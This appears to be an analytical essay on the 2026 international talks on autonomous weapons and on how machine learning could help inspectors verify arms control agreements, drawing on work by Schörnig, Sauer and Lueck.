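The CCW talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. In the December 2025 version of the course unit, Schoernig and Sauer thought that the participants' ideas about regulation were slowly converging but that political will was missing, an assessment that fits the events of 2026 fairly well.

On 4 September, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, its chair later told delegates (United Nations, 2026). World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that 128 states define lethal autonomous weapons in the text and affirm the need for meaningful human control. The text is not binding. Fersen's critical German commentary, *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026), reports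 that the United States and Russia pushed into the night for softer wording. Campaigners complained that the text fell short on weapons designed to strike people directly, the weapons the Red Cross most wants to prohibit.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with this text. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed that states negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

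*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of the outcome on 21 November. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. A news report focused on diplomats' failure to agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which the United States, among others, opposed. The accounts are compatible, because states may now draft an instrument but haven't promised that it will become law.

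This is late and partial progress toward what Schörnig recommended in 2018. Autonomous weapons "are already a reality", according to the Red Cross paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, August 2026). A ban would no longer be purely preventive, because some armies would have to give up weapons they have or are about to get.

Much will also depend on how the prohibited weapons are defined. Germany has supported a binding protocol since 2024, but Fersen points out how little it wants to prohibit. The defence ministry's definition covers only weapons that are intended primarily to kill people, act without any human influence and learn from what they do. The second drone attacks vehicles, so it would fall outside this definition even if it met the other two conditions. The ministry's AI policy, in force since April 2026, also states that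 not every use of a weapon requires human interaction. Sauer and his colleague Vanessa Vohs welcomed the policy in July, but this does not show what Schörnig thinks of it.

Even on Schialer's timetable, a draft would have taken until 2028, while drone developers work in cycles of weeks. An instrument that banned specific processors or programs would be out of date before anyone signed it. A rule about who selects the target would last longer, which is a good practical reason to write the instrument as Schörnig and Sauer suggest, even if nobody has yet worked out how inspectors would check compliance.

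## Using AI to check that states keep agreements

Even if inspectors never find a good way to check the software in a drone, software could help them check other things. Schörnig expected this in his 2018 policy paper and argued for it at greater length in the Spotlight "AI for Arms Control" (Schörnig 2022). He thought exaggerated hopes and unjustified fears dominated the debate about AI. To counter both, he described small projects and what they could realistically do.

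He was writing for arms control experts, many of whom, he says, didn't know the new methods and hesitated to use them. He drew on a workshop that PRIF and SIPRI held in September 2020 and on his longer book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool* (Schörnig, 2022). In the notes to *AI for Arms Control* (Schörnig, 2022), he calls a PRIF report by a former student, Nico Lueck, one of the seminal texts on the subject. That report, *Machine Learning-powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (2019), explains in more detail how several of the projects worked.

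### How much verification has to achieve

Schörnig had already explained why inspections matter in a conference paper, *Weapons Verification with High-Tech?* (Schörnig, 2019), which Reuter, Altmann and colleagues published in *Science Peace Security ’19* (2019). Like Altmann, he argues that even an agreement every party wants can fail if the parties suspect each other of cheating. Verification should remove that suspicion, but very intrusive inspections would expose military secrets and, in the worst case, help the inspecting side prepare a surprise attack.

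Schörnig therefore accepts some uncertainty in verification. He thinks it should make cheating not worthwhile and reveal a violation early enough for the other parties to react. By this fairly low standard, an AI tool that misses some violations may still be useful, as long as a government considering cheating can't predict which ones.

Schörnig uses the Open Skies Treaty to show how suspicious states and the public can be of inspections. Its observation flights are meant to build trust, but he notes that the media often call the specially certified aircraft "spy planes". His 2019 Spotlight was about a possible US withdrawal. The United States gave notice in May 2020, according to *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP). SWP argued that national satellites could not replace the flights because only a few states have them. The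 United States left that November and Russia followed in 2021. By the time Schörnig published his Spotlight on AI, the treaty had lost its two most powerful members even though its cameras worked well.

### Reading documents

SIPRI devoted part of a 1987 book to using computers for this work, before Schörnig took an interest in the idea. Programmers then still wrote the rules that a program followed, and computers had little memory or processing power. Machine learning software finds the patterns itself. In Schörnig's example, people label photos as cats or dogs, and the software looks for statistical similarities and builds a model that can classify a new photo. The software can also sort unlabelled data into groups without human help.

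Schörnig cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of what AI can do when the rules are clear and there are no surprises. Inspectors rarely work under such conditions. But he points out that AI can still be useful by taking over some of their work, even if it doesn't outperform them.

One such task is reading foreign-language sources. Many arms control experts learned some Russian during the Cold War, but few can discuss technical matters in Chinese, Farsi or Korean. Translation programs such as DeepL already gave them access to newspapers, government statements and social media in these languages. Schörnig suggested training such software on technical vocabulary and having it pick out relevant material. He also mentioned a DARPA programme for translating speech and a project outside arms control that made old scans usable. Trained software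 can work out the right order of the text on a scanned page, where ordinary text recognition often reads straight across two columns or mixes a caption into the main text.

### Recognising mills, weapons and explosions

Schörnig's examples of image analysis are more specialised. In one project, analysts trained software to recognise from Flickr photos whether a nuclear facility was running. In another, software learned to find smuggled small arms in X-ray images of shipping containers. Lueck explains that ports handle far too many containers for people to examine each one, so officials choose a sample by origin, destination and declared contents. A team at University College London showed that software could look for weapons in the X-rays instead. Developers must first train it on many images labelled with the right answer, such as "warhead" or "no warhead", and it then estimates how likely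 each label is for a new container.

Another project dealt with uranium mills, which produce a precursor of reactor fuel and nuclear weapons. In satellite images they closely resemble harmless copper mills. Schörnig writes that the researchers trained an AI to distinguish them. According to Lueck, though, the program assessed individual buildings and the size of the site, then followed a decision tree that people had defined in advance. If so, it was closer to the older kind of AI than to the machine learning Schörnig describes.

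He also imagined uses that nobody had yet developed for inspectors. A customs officer might photograph an unknown device and have software suggest its purpose, or an analyst might use a program to search hours of surveillance video and flag the few minutes in which something happens.

Nuclear test monitoring offers the most data. The organisation set up for the test ban treaty has planned a network of 336 stations in 89 countries to detect explosions underground, under water and in the air and to measure radioactive particles. A weak or distant earthquake can look like a test. Computers in Vienna sort the signals first, but they make so many mistakes that analysts have to rework the results.

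In 2009, four research groups presented prototypes trained on about ten years of signals with known causes. Conventional statistics separated the groups of signals with something like a straight line, which was too simple for the data. Machine learning could draw a more complicated boundary. Lueck reports that all the prototypes made the analysts' work easier, although the researchers didn't consider them ready for use.

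Similar methods could help peacekeepers monitor military vehicles by sound and ground vibrations. In a project in Bochum, researchers placed sensors up to 200 metres apart and distinguished five types of wheeled and tracked vehicles by engine noise, with a success rate of 69 to 98 per cent. Lueck expected machine learning to keep the rate near the top of that range, even in the rain. But the sensors could hardly identify an individual vehicle, because its engine sounds different after wear or a repair. Peacekeepers might therefore know that a tank had passed on five occasions, but not whether it was the same tank each time.

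### From proof of concept to 2026

Schörnig's account of the technology is now out of date. The reading tasks no longer need special projects, since general-purpose language models can translate technical documents and read badly scanned pages, and phones can translate speech as people talk. An inspectorate still can't simply paste a state's confidential declarations into a commercial service, mainly because of data protection.

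The specialised tools seem to have progressed more slowly. In 2022 Schörnig described the projects on nuclear facilities, mills and containers as proofs of concept, meaning their developers had shown that the idea could work but not that inspectors could rely on it. In 2019 Lueck had found no evidence that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used machine learning to analyse overhead images. The agency's research plan listed this as an innovation still to be developed and did not give it high priority.

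*Arms control and EDT*, a chapter of the EUNPDC eLearning course by Schörnig and Sauer, cites a poll in which 86 per cent of respondents at the IAEA were very or somewhat confident that AI could help with surveillance for nuclear safeguards. The figure, which the agency published in 2020, is good evidence that inspectors were open to the technology, but not that the tools worked.

PRIF's statements from November 2026 still sound cautious. PRIF Blog doesn't present the individual projects from the institute's summer workshop because they are at an early stage. According to idw's *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026), a press release on the latest CNTR Monitor, AI can help select and evaluate data if developers make it trustworthy. The release calls on Germany to support new verification technologies in negotiations and to fund the step from basic research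 to application.

Civilian image recognition has improved greatly since 2022, so a lack of capable software is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay. Inspectors need tools tested on their particular task, and they need states to accept the results.

### Why people still have to check the alarms

Even a good tool leaves people a lot of work, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agency has 10,000 satellite images, 10 of which show a violation. Its software catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless images. It finds 9 violations but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless images, so analysts must check about 109 alarms to find the 9 real ones.

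This still saves a lot of time. At 30 seconds per image, an analyst would need 83 hours to look at all 10,000 images, but less than an hour for the 109 that raised an alarm. Even at ten minutes per alarm, the analysts would finish within 20 hours. But if the agency passed the alarms straight on to the treaty's members, roughly eleven out of twelve accusations would be false, and governments would soon stop taking them seriously.

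One violation also remains among the 9,891 images that the software didn't flag. As Lueck explains, such software produces probabilities, and people decide what to do with them. The agency could set it to raise an alarm at a lower probability, which might catch the missed violation but would also produce more false alarms. Better software, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would give the analysts about 19 alarms, almost half of them real. Because violations are rare, even a small error rate among the harmless images can produce as many false alarms as real ones.

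The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the software performs as well in use as in testing. Lueck warns that people can manipulate machine learning with misleading input. A government that hides a uranium mill has a strong reason to make it look like a copper mill, and it may know which features the software checks.

### Can inspectors trust a black box?

Schörnig concedes that AI is a "black box", since even its programmer often can't tell which correlations it relies on. He hopes that "explainable AI" will help. Lueck gives the example of a program that reports a 93 per cent likelihood that an object is a cat and adds that it has fur, paws and claws. But Lueck also notes that methods people can follow tend to be less accurate. The program for uranium mills was easier to explain, because an inspector could show a government each step that led to the result.

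The lack of an explanation matters less when people can check the result another way. If the software flags an X-ray, a customs officer can open the container, so the reason for the alarm hardly matters. With a faint seismic signal, an analyst may have little to go on except another calculation, so an explanation matters more. It also matters when the software misses a violation, because no alarm prompts anyone to look.

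Schörnig also warns that the software depends heavily on its training data, which people have to select carefully. He thinks international organisations have an advantage because they often own excellent datasets. Those datasets probably cover ordinary events better than violations, since an archive of seismic data contains many earthquakes but very few secret nuclear tests.

### Can states trust the inspectors' software?

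A state accused of breaking an agreement may reject the software's findings even if the inspectors trust them. Schörnig and Sauer leave open whether governments would accept findings from algorithms they can't understand. In the Spotlight, Schörnig acknowledges that someone could use complex algorithms for espionage or manipulation. He suggests that multinational teams develop them within impartial institutions, and he considers it important to verify the code. This is more realistic than inspecting a drone's software, because an international agency has less reason than an army to keep its code secret. But as with drones, revealing the code makes the software easier to fool.

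Some states may object to the software because it reveals too much. Lueck recalls that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could X-ray missile canisters only at a resolution too low to show design details. The Open Skies Treaty limits photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, although commercial satellites can match or exceed that. Lueck thinks states with a lead in intelligence gathering have little interest in better technology for everyone else. AI could make such disputes worse because it can extract more information from a coarse image, and a government that accepted the 30-centimetre limit might reasonably say it never agreed to reveal that much.

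The same technology could also protect secrets. Citing an earlier study, Lueck notes that a machine, unlike a human inspector, can ignore everything irrelevant to the treaty. A scanner might report only whether a canister contains a forbidden missile and then delete the image. The host would have to trust that the scanner really deletes it, which again requires verifying the code.

Lueck expects less resistance to AI for clearing mines, because hardly any state has a security interest in leaving them undiscovered. Such software can help distinguish a buried mine from a drinks can on a radar image.

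In their course chapter, Schörnig and Sauer conclude that AI should assist human officials, not replace them. They think new technologies could improve arms control significantly but probably won't revolutionise it, and they doubt that technology can make up for a lack of trust. In the Spotlight, Schörnig gives much the same advice about human inspectors and adds that autonomous verification shouldn't even be the ultimate aim. But he sounds more hopeful there about the politics, because he expects AI to weaken the position of those who argue that reliable verification is impossible. He also urges arms control experts to talk to AI specialists about using AI in their own fields.

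Both views are defensible. If inspectors would catch a rival cheating, a government doesn't have to trust that rival to be honest, but it still has to trust the inspectors to be fair and believe that the agreement is worth having. Better software can take away a reluctant government's excuse that nobody could check compliance, but the government can still refuse to sign. That excuse still holds for autonomous weapons, because none of the projects in the Spotlight could enable an inspector to determine whether a human or a machine had selected a target.

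Some verification can take place without a treaty. CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), which announces the new CNTR Monitor, notes that few treaties with formal verification remain and presents the volume as a study of verification "with and without treaties". Anyone can run software on commercial satellite images without any government's agreement. But people still have to check what the software flags, and without a treaty they may have no right to visit the site.
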